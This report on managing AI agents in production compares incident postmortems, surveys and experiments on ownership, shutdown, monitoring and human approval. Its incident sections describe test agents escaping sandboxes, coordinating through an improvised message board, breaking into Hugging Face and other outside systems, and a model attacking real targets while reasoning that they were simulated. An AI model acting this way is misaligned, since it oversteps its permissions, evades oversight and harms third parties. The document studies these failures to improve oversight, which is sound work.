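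The testers' role was also only advisory. Safety tests could block a launch, but tests for faults such as deception were mostly used to track progress. Under OpenAI's new rule, concerns about behaviour can block a launch even if they rest on judgement and the metrics look good. OpenAI doesn't explain who may invoke the rule or how many testers must have concerns, and it can't reasonably block every update over a vague feeling. A smaller team could let any tester's objection hold a release until a named manager has written down why it should go ahead.

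### Anthropic's slower discoveries

*A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults at Anthropic that were much harder to see than sycophancy, which was obvious once enough people had used the model. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which gave worse answers. Deployments on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Users started complaining in early August, but staff couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and didn't open an investigation until late in the month.

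On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the first fault much worse. Complaints jumped, but nobody immediately connected them with the change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Engineers began deploying a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished installing it on Anthropic's own services on 16 September. Anthropic declared the whole incident resolved on 17 September, according to its status log, *Model output quality* (2025).

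A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is very hard to catch by testing. Suppose an agent normally fails on 2% of tasks and the fault raises this to 2.8%. By the formula for comparing two failure rates, a team would need about 5,700 runs of each version to detect the rise reliably. Anthropic's fault was even harder to detect because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so many affected requests still ended well. The fault also affected users unevenly, which the average didn't show. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent back to it, so a few people had repeated problems while most noticed nothing.

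Privacy rules also slowed the investigation, since they limit when engineers may read conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback. One of the August deployments had removed an old workaround because engineers believed they had fixed the problem behind it, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. Even a careful change record wouldn't have warned them, because nobody knew about that bug.

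Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and promising to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Seven months later it published another report of the same kind, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about its coding agent. This time Anthropic could quickly confirm that its servers were fine, which may mean that the earlier improvements had helped. The faults were in the product built around the model:

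- On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. Users found it less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change with a bug that made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. The agent became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
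- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep replies short. This made the agent worse at coding, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, a range of tests, and Anthropic's own staff, many of whom were using a different version from the public one. The instruction had passed weeks of internal testing, but when investigators ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop.

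LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) complains that Anthropic silently degraded the product for seven weeks before explaining why. "Silently" is an unfair description of the 4 March change, because Anthropic announced it inside the product and users could undo it, though most kept the default. But LeadDev is right that a detailed explanation weeks later doesn't help developers during the incident. A team whose coding agent gets worse in late March has to decide whether to look for the fault in its own work, and a short notice from the supplier would save it days.

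| Faulty change | Went live | Corrected | What revealed it | New release rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | 28–29 April | Early usage and users' feedback | Concerns about behaviour can block a launch |
| Anthropic's three server faults | 5, 25 and 26 August 2025 | 2–16 September, later on Amazon's cloud | Users' reports | Continuous quality tests on live systems |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Users' reports | A waiting period, broader tests and a gradual rollout if a change might reduce intelligence |
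| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Users' reports | Better automated code review, and more staff on the public version |
| Claude Code, shorter replies | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Broader tests, after users' reports | A broad set of tests for every edit to the agent's instructions |

Neither company says which role had the authority to withdraw a change. Both write "we" throughout, so the reports don't show whether an on-call engineer could have acted alone.

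Users reported almost all the problems in the table, despite testing. Relying on user reports works for a coding agent because programmers are annoyed by worse code and report it, whereas a customer who gets too large a refund has little reason to report the error.

### Three warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report published with it on 26 August show that staff had three chances to notice what was coming.

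In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents that were supposed to work separately left each other notes. The team also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test who were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken over a shared internal service. They took it offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

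The leaders of the July response could have kept the tests switched off. They didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call staff had seen it in June. They had the authority and time that a risk owner needs, but not the knowledge. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concentrated on these missed warnings. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treated the case as a failure of incident response. That reading is persuasive because whether to stop a test after an alert, and when to restart it, are ordinary on-call decisions, even though nobody could have planned for the particular software flaws that the agents found.

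Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a new alert at OpenAI led investigators to a set of Hugging Face credentials. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. OpenAI did not connect the two investigations until then. It disclosed its role the next day.

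OpenAI is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve its restart. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

The 30-minute rule matters because it makes stopping the default. On 27 June, responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule they would have needed a reason to let it run, and they had none, since they had already established that the activity was real. The rule would have helped only if OpenAI had ranked that alert among the most severe, which is uncertain. With almost no effort, a manager can adopt the same rule for an agent that handles refunds.

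OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring, which uses AI to read the models' reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitoring with hindsight from this incident, and it is easier to detect a known kind of incident than a new one.

### A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner

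OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By Friday it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into the systems of outside organisations. On Monday it notified the three organisations and Irregular, the company that had built the test environments. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

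Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. This is the team-boundary problem again, but between companies working under a contract. Each could assume that the other had checked the connection, and neither was watching the tests as they ran.

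Anthropic decided to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This is sensible for whoever commissions the work, because arguments about blame then don't delay the fix. It leaves open who should check the connection next time, a question that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) largely settles. Anthropic has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to verifying the environment before every evaluation, telling the model what is out of bounds, and monitoring each run in real time so that a violation ends the run and alerts a person.

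According to the same post, Anthropic had been moving people to security work since April, including about 150 product engineers, and had paused most new product features. Most of the teams had met their targets by early summer. But the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. For most of these, Anthropic only ran automated reviews of a sample of the records afterwards.

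The July review also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic discloses in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The July search had covered only the tests in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, but mistaken beliefs about internet access had caused the incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case as serious. Any team that looks for more victims after an incident should likewise search well beyond the places it already suspects.

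### One hour at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, responded much faster. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a maintainer rejected it. The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

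AISI disabled access to the models for all users later that day and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law. It told GitHub, which hosts the software project, before publishing its report on 4 August, and the two worked together to notify the people the agents had contacted. AISI also began auditing its past evaluations, whose records contain close to four million messages (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*).

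The quick response was partly luck. Nobody was monitoring the exercise itself, and AISI's general security monitoring caught the activity only because the traffic looked odd. Agents causing the same harm through ordinary-looking traffic might have continued for much longer.

Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Most companies probably have similar decisions that were sensible for a weaker model but that nobody has reviewed since. One remedy is for risk owners to record which model version they accepted a risk for, and to let the acceptance expire when the version changes. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*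 (2026) confirms that such access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

That assessment came out on 23 October, the same day as UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Both follow-ups mainly examine why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 behaved as it did, but the Institute's technical paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), is also relevant to alert triage. The researchers replayed the exercise in simulation. In its written reasoning, the model frequently treated its targets as simulated, on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation, so an on-call engineer shouldn't close an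 alert because the agent wrote that it was in a test.

### Detection and notification compared

| Incident | Harmful activity began | The organisation found out | What revealed it | Affected parties told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | An internal alert, then evidence from Hugging Face | 20 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April 2026 for the earliest | 24 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's announcement | From 27 July |
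| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August | Collecting records for METR | By 9 September |
| UK AISI | 25 July 2026 | 28 July | General security monitoring | By 4 August |

OpenAI took about three days to recognise its faulty update, and Anthropic took weeks to recognise most of its own. Agents that strayed from their tests went undetected for between three days and about seven months. This is largely because a bad update affects many customers, who know which company to complain to, while a stray agent harms a few outsiders, who may not notice. Hugging Face did notice, but it had to investigate without knowing who the attacker was.

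Once the organisations knew what had happened, they told the people affected fairly quickly. OpenAI did so the same day and AISI within a week. Anthropic took three days over a weekend, about as long as EU data protection law normally allows for notifying a regulator of a breach. Most of the delay in the test incidents therefore came before anyone in charge knew there was an incident to report. A company with a good notification procedure but poor monitoring would still have told its victims months late. With faulty updates, outsiders can wait to be told even after the company has begun to investigate, as Claude Code's users did.

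The reports don't give a useful rate of failure. Agents went out of bounds in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about 8%, while the three incidents that Anthropic first disclosed involved 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. The rates differ mostly because the agents had different tasks and different access to the internet. All these models also ran without some of the safeguards that customers get, so the retailer can't use either figure to predict how often its refund agent will fail.

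### Limits of self-reporting

An organisation can only report the incidents it has found. In a July post, Anthropic reported three, but there were at least four. An organisation's first explanation can also be the one that suits it. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its makers intend. A month later, Anthropic also identified two alignment problems, one of them a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The July explanation reflected better on the product Anthropic sells, though the company may simply have learned more by August.

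In its first notice (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but didn't mention the warnings in May and June, which became public five weeks later. Even in the full report, OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, which is what another engineering manager would most want to know. OpenAI is reviewing its response process separately. Thompson's objection to the September 11 commission applies here too, because the next decision-maker can learn little from a report that attributes every decision to "we".

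Later versions of an incident report are often better. The programmer Simon Willison had criticised OpenAI's first post about sycophancy as "relatively thin", but Willison (2025) welcomed the second as similar to a good outage report. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that revising an account is not a sign of failure if the corrections are dated, because readers can then see what the organisation knew and when.

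Outsiders provide a stronger check. Fortune (2026) reports that by late July, Hugging Face had published 23 pages on the intrusion, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its first notice. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigation of the OpenAI models' behaviour. AISI released some of the prompts from its exercise, and Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) contrasts this with the two companies' practice. Even preparing for an outside review can help. Anthropic found its fourth incident while doing so.

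## Measurements and surveys of teams that run agents

Incident reports come from organisations where something went wrong, so they can't show how many teams have a named owner for each agent, or how many could stop one outside working hours. Most counts across teams have so far come from surveys, and companies that sell security or debugging products paid for many of these. University researchers and a financial regulator have also studied these questions, and Amazon and Anthropic have published figures about agents their own engineers use.

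### Owners and off switches

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) is a university survey of 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors, and 130 central banks and other regulators, supported by the UK's Foreign Office. Of the firms, 52% were at least piloting agents. The centre asked who should be primarily responsible when AI does harm. Among regulators, 38% chose the financial firm, compared with 18% of firms and 16% of vendors. Firms and vendors more often preferred to decide case by case (35% and 39%).

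Deciding case by case can work between two companies that have a contract, but inside one company, staff end up looking for the owner after the harm has happened. But the centre asked what ought to happen between organisations, so its figures don't show how many firms have named an owner.

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people in such jobs about AI systems in general (ISACA, 2026). Asked who would ultimately be responsible if a system caused serious harm at their organisation, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the head of information security. Another 20% didn't know. A board has plenty of authority, but it fails the test of knowledge, authority and time because it doesn't know what an agent paid on Saturday and probably won't meet before Monday.

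ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and only 12% had a documented shutdown process that their organisation tested regularly. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% didn't know whether they had a documented process at all. Some of these people are auditors who would never have to stop an agent themselves, and a colleague may know how to do it. Even if we leave out the 39%, only about 20% (12/61) had a regularly tested process. ISACA sells AI courses and certificates, so it benefits from alarming results.

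Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2026), examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025. It gives no counts and doesn't name the firms, but its supervisors didn't have to rely on one employee's survey answers, and APRA has no product to sell. Most firms recognised that existing rules covered AI, but few had put governance into practice. They were weak at monitoring AI after launch, controlling changes to it and retiring it. Their contracts rarely had specific terms on model updates or incident notification, which a firm needs to learn of changes before its customers do. APRA now expects clear ownership from design to retirement, and an inventory of AI tools and uses.

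Public filings provide evidence that doesn't depend on survey answers. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) examines the filings of 100 of the largest US money managers and reports that 75 disclosed some use of AI. Of those 75, 24 disclosed a formal policy for governing it. A firm may have a policy that it doesn't disclose, and a policy may not name anyone as responsible for the risk.

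The same paper cites an informal LinkedIn poll in which 88% of finance professionals reported no working governance framework for agents. It argues that the true figure is probably higher, because people who follow AI closely were more likely to vote. But the poll could easily overstate the figure, since people annoyed about missing governance also have a reason to vote.

Interviews give some idea of why risks go without an owner. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who had worked on risks in agents for users. The developers acted more readily on a risk if it threatened the product's performance or a client's needs, and were more hesitant if the remedy would delay the schedule or seemed to be someone else's job. IBM had an AI ethics board and governance software at the time, but the researchers didn't assess how well these covered agents.

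Eight of the 35 developers worried about agents breaking their written rules, and one said such constraints were "not really constraints". Another developer's agent drew the security team's attention by trying to find and delete the root folder, which holds everything on a computer. All 35 worked for one company, as did the three people who coded the interviews, so other companies may differ. But an explicit list of owners would help a developer who sees a risk and thinks it belongs to someone else.

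### Agents that nobody has listed

A company can't name an owner for an agent it doesn't know about. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that an inventory has to come first. It should show which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active.

Few companies seem to keep a real-time list of their agents. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that gives advice on computer security, and the vendor Strata, only 21% of organisations had such a list, and 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system everywhere. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations could not clearly tell the two apart.

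How companies give agents access helps explain this. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that 43% of organisations used a shared account for agents, and 31% let agents work under a human user's identity. Only 36% gave an agent its own identity, and many organisations mixed these methods. If the refund agent shared an account with the clerks, the log of the $180 refund would show only that account, and the engineer on call would have to work out whether a clerk or the agent had issued the refund before she knew what to stop.

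Surveys of how often agents cause incidents are much less useful. The Cloud Security Alliance published two in April 2026, five days apart. In the first, which the security company Zenity commissioned, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The second put the share with agent-related incidents at 65% (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports that Token Security commissioned the second survey, which had 418 responses.

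Sampling error in a survey of 418 people is only about five percentage points. The rest of the gap may come from the wording, since an agent-related incident isn't necessarily a security incident, or from differences in the kinds of people the two surveys reached. Neither figure is a good estimate of how likely a particular manager's agent is to cause trouble.

Both sponsors sell security products, so they benefit from high numbers. A sponsor can choose the questions and publicise the most alarming answers without falsifying anything. Token Security's survey also found that 82% of organisations had unknown agents in their systems, a problem that a company might well pay a vendor to solve.

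The vendors' general picture is still believable, because APRA and ISACA found similar gaps and neither sells software for controlling agents. But hardly anyone has a reason to pay for a survey showing that most agents have owners, so this agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks.

### AI-written code and unstable releases

Researchers have studied software releases for much longer than they have studied who owns agents. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is the Google research programme behind the 2019 survey finding on heavyweight approval. Its 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption went with a 7.2% fall in release stability and a 1.5% fall in throughput, the rate at which teams deliver changes. DORA's 2025 survey covered nearly 5,000 people, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*. By then, heavier AI use went with more software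 released, but the releases were still less stable.

Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026), from a company that sells debugging tools, summarises DORA's 2025 result as an almost 10% rise in code instability. DORA compares people who use AI more with people who use it less, although Lightrun's wording suggests a change over time. The two groups may differ in other ways. For example, a company under pressure to release quickly may adopt AI and also skip tests, and the skipped tests could cause many of the failures. Statistical adjustment helps only with the factors that researchers asked about.

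Other surveys cover damage directly. In July and August 2026, the debugging company Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies with complex, critical software (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). Of these leaders, 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026), published by Qodo, which sells code review tools, draws on a survey of 500 US engineers and engineering leaders. A quarter reported that AI-written code had directly caused a complete outage at their organisation.

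These percentages sound worse than they are, because a big company makes so many changes that it will almost certainly have at least one bad one. Suppose only one AI-assisted change in 1,000 causes an incident, and a company makes 2,000 such changes in six months. If the changes are independent, the chance of at least one incident is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

A tool that was safe 99.9% of the time would still lead to a headline much like Undo's. The figure also needs a comparison with hand-written code, because nearly all of the 300 leaders would probably have reported an incident linked to that too if Undo had asked.

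Undo's other answers may be more useful to a manager. The leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached customers before their engineers fully understood it, and that engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. These are managers' guesses about how other people spend their time. In a survey by NeuBird AI (2026), a company that sells AI for handling incidents, 74% of executives said their organisation was using AI to deal with problems such as missed alerts, but only 39% of engineers said the same. If the two groups can disagree that much about whether a tool is in use, leaders' estimates of debugging time could easily be wrong by several hours.

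The surveys disagree about speed. DORA found that AI users released more, while 79% of the leaders Undo surveyed thought their release cycles were no faster. The difference may reflect the old, complicated software at the companies Undo chose. The surveys agree that much of the burden comes after release. APRA independently found that the volume and speed of AI-assisted development were straining change and release controls. A team that starts writing code with AI should therefore expect to need more capacity for testing and repairs, though nobody can say how much.

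### Undocumented prompts and moving models

*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour et al., 2024) examined 1,262 changes to prompts, the instructions that developers write for a model, in 243 public software projects on GitHub. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Programmers normally write a short note describing each change they save, but these notes mentioned only 21.9% of the prompt changes.

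The saved history still contains the old and new wording. But an engineer in the middle of an incident usually reads the notes first, and nearly four out of five of them didn't mention that a prompt had changed. Many public projects are hobbies or experiments, so a company with a change procedure may do better. The retailer could avoid most of this problem with a small program that rejects any edit to the refund agent's instructions unless the note explains how the agent's behaviour should change.

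Changes to the model itself became a public controversy in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programming answers that would run unedited fell from 52% to 10%. GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model, got much better at the prime-number task over the same months, although many people took the GPT-4 results as proof that the model was getting worse. Part of the fall in programming came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code. These would cause a program that tried to run the whole answer to fail, though a person could ignore them.

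In 2026, Xu and Wu found the same mix of gains, losses and formatting problems in newer OpenAI models. Models are much better than they were in 2023, but a team still can't assume that an update will improve its agent.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams whose agents were in production or on trial with real users. Some teams kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade would have broken part of the agent's work. Of the teams interviewed, 75% had no formal benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and relied on live comparisons or experts' opinions. Benchmarks are hard to build for specialised work, but without one, a team will have trouble noticing a change that affects only a few kinds of case.

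### How closely people watch

Pan and colleagues also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in production or on trial. In 68% of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to judge whether the agent worked well. These designs were cautious. If each step is 99% reliable, an agent completes ten steps without error about 90% of the time, compared with 82% for the 20 steps that the refund agent takes to handle a complaint.

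Pan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through their own professional networks and events between July and October 2025, and they don't treat the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Teams with working agents were probably also more willing to talk than teams whose agents had failed.

More than 92% of the agents mainly served people, and about 8% served other software. This suggests that the boundary failures Iyer analyzes may have been less common among early agents than Iyer's emphasis on them implies. However, the refund agent would count as serving people because its users are customers, even though it sends every refund to finance's ledger.

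*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) uses records of what Anthropic's customers did, whereas surveys record what people remember or believe. New users of Claude Code let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users.

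Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving every step and instead watching for trouble. That is plausible, but people who distrust the agent may give up long before their 750th session, so the experienced group probably contains a larger share of people who trusted it from the start. Watching also requires someone at the screen, and while a programmer can interrupt an agent that is editing the wrong file, nobody is watching the refund agent at midnight.

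Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's 2026 description of "auto mode", which lets software make some of these decisions. This figure, like the rejection rates that IMDA suggests tracking, is hard to interpret until someone rechecks a sample of the approved requests.

| Source | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Deployed systems in which a person intervenes within ten steps | 68% |
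| Anthropic's autonomy study | Tool calls by agents of its business customers that seemed to have a person involved in some way | 73% |
| Anthropic's auto-mode account | Permission requests that Claude Code users approved | 93% |
| ISACA | Professionals who said that people approve most AI actions beforehand | 36% |

These figures on human oversight can't be averaged, because a person can be involved in a run without approving the step that causes the damage. ISACA's 36% is the closest to what a manager would normally mean by approval. Another 26% of its respondents said that people reviewed selected decisions afterwards, and 20% didn't know how people oversaw AI decisions.

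Anthropic also estimated that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This average is a poor guide to any particular agent, because most calls by a coding agent read or edit files, while nearly every successful run of the refund agent ends by sending money. The retailer needs to count its own irreversible calls, which takes an afternoon with the logs.

### Agents as first responders

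Some companies, including Amazon on the team that runs the servers for Kiro, now have an agent investigate an alarm before any person does. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's replies were stalling partway through. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the agent had posted a diagnosis with supporting evidence and a recommended next step. The engineer on call read it, decided what to do and typed one sentence.

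The diagnosis left two possible causes, a bug or a capacity problem, so the human still had to choose between them. The agent was useful because it read a large amount of data quickly. In an earlier incident that seemed to affect a whole model, it matched every error to the server group that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two groups. An engineer could do the same but probably wouldn't on a weekend night.

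The agent only read information in 96.9% of its tool calls. That high share doesn't rule out serious damage, since a single command deleted PocketOS's database. The agent's read-only credentials for the team's cloud accounts are a stronger protection because they prevent it from changing those accounts. This caution makes sense after the previous December's Cost Explorer outage, which Amazon blamed on a misconfigured role, according to TechTarget.

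The team chose this incident to show its product at its best, and Amazon sells Kiro. Somarouthu reports that engineers have made hundreds of corrections over thousands of runs but gives no rate of wrong diagnoses. The agent reuses these corrections in every later investigation, and the system for storing them once accepted whatever text was pending. A wrong correction could mislead many investigations, so the agent's memory needs change control too. Engineers on the team review the agent's written playbooks as they would code.

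Anthropic uses its own model in a similar way when the systems that test and release its code fail. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports a median time of 14 minutes to a first analysis. Every change to the code still has a named human owner and needs approval. A separate agent, which works with an engineer's own permissions, can automatically widen or withdraw a new feature's release, so it has more power than the investigating agent at Kiro. Anthropic is also advertising a product here, and the 14 minutes measure how fast an analysis appeared, not how often it was right. AWS goes further and advertises "up to 75%" shorter repair times for its incident agent, which is the best result reported by customers and partners who tried it early.

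An engineer at Anthropic gives a more mixed account. In a 2026 talk, Alex Palcuie, whose job is to keep Claude running, says plainly that Claude cannot fix its own incidents (Palcuie, in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*).

Palcuie considers the model superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve he asked it about a rise in server errors that he would have filed as an ordinary bug. The model traced the errors to about 200 accounts, all sending exactly 22 images. It then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way, most of them dormant, and concluded that this was fraud.

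Claude has more trouble explaining what the evidence means. Anthropic's servers store intermediate results so that they don't have to process a long conversation again for every word. When this store fails, the servers redo a lot of work, and the graphs show requests and errors rising together. Claude repeatedly concluded that demand had grown and Anthropic needed more servers, and Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. Adding a warning to its instructions helped in this case, but he expects it to confuse correlation with cause in other situations too. He also finds it poor at identifying causes in post-incident reviews, because it settles on one cause too quickly and doesn't know the system's history.

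Palcuie works for the company that sells the model, so he has no commercial reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. His evidence is one engineer's experience, and newer models may do better. Still, choosing between a capacity problem and something else is the kind of decision that Kiro's agent left to a human. Undo's survey provides similar evidence, with 93% of leaders saying that something an AI made up had led their staff to misdiagnose a fault, although this again counts companies where it happened at least once.

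A misdiagnosis is more dangerous when the agent can act on it. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) responds to a proposal by Boris Tane, who has started a company to put agents on call and have them wake a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein expects such agents to fix many incidents, but also expects that one will eventually encounter a fault it doesn't understand, try several repairs and make things worse. The people who join the incident will then have to untangle the original fault from the agent's changes, possibly while the agent is still making more.

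This is a prediction, and Hochstein doesn't cite a case in which an on-call agent has done it. The argument is convincing mainly for agents with permission to make repairs. Kiro's read-only credentials rule out most of that scenario, although a wrong diagnosis stated confidently could still mislead a tired engineer. Palcuie also worries that if agents handle all the easy incidents, junior engineers will get no practice before the hard ones, which read-only access doesn't prevent.

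The sources that promote these agents and those that doubt them agree on quite a lot. Agents collect evidence faster than people do, and at both Kiro and Anthropic a person still approves the important repairs. The retailer could therefore let an agent read its logs, and perhaps withdraw the refund agent's access, but it shouldn't let the agent restart refunds or rewrite the payment tool. The alarm should call the engineer and the agent at the same time, so that when she arrives there is some evidence ready and no repair is half-finished.

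Even then, the retailer might gain less than you would expect from the 13 minutes. Nearly all the damage from the Friday release came in the 18 hours before anyone noticed the problem, and no alert fired in that time. In NeuBird AI's survey, 78% of organisations had experienced at least one incident that triggered no alert, and an agent that waits for an alert can't investigate those.

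## Experiments on approval, review and accountability

Experiments can show whether human approval stops faults, because the researchers plant the faults and know how many there are to find. Surveys can only count the companies that require approval. Psychologists ran such experiments in flight simulators in the 1990s, and several groups have recently run them with AI agents. The results should make managers less confident in human approvals, second signatures and named accountable people, though each can help under some conditions.

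### Accountable for what?

People who work with a mostly reliable automatic aid tend to stop checking its work, which psychologists call automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a test with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. All of them had gauges and a map, and half also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew the gauges were always right. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall (about 89, compared with 84).

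In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces these errors in a similar simulated flight. Some students were accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. The rest were accountable only for a narrower part of the job, such as responding quickly, or for nothing. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias, but those accountable for a narrower part did not. A manager who counts only how many refunds a clerk clears in an hour likewise holds her accountable for speed rather than accuracy.

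Professionals may react differently. *Automation bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. Perhaps pilots already feel answerable for the aircraft, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. If so, naming an owner should help most where nobody felt responsible before, as with the fit between the agent's refunds and the ledger software.

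The effects of accountability also depend on whether people answer for their results or their process. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Forecasters held accountable for getting the answer right became more accurate than those held accountable for good reasoning, and the gap grew. Accountability for reasoning made people better at sharing what they knew.

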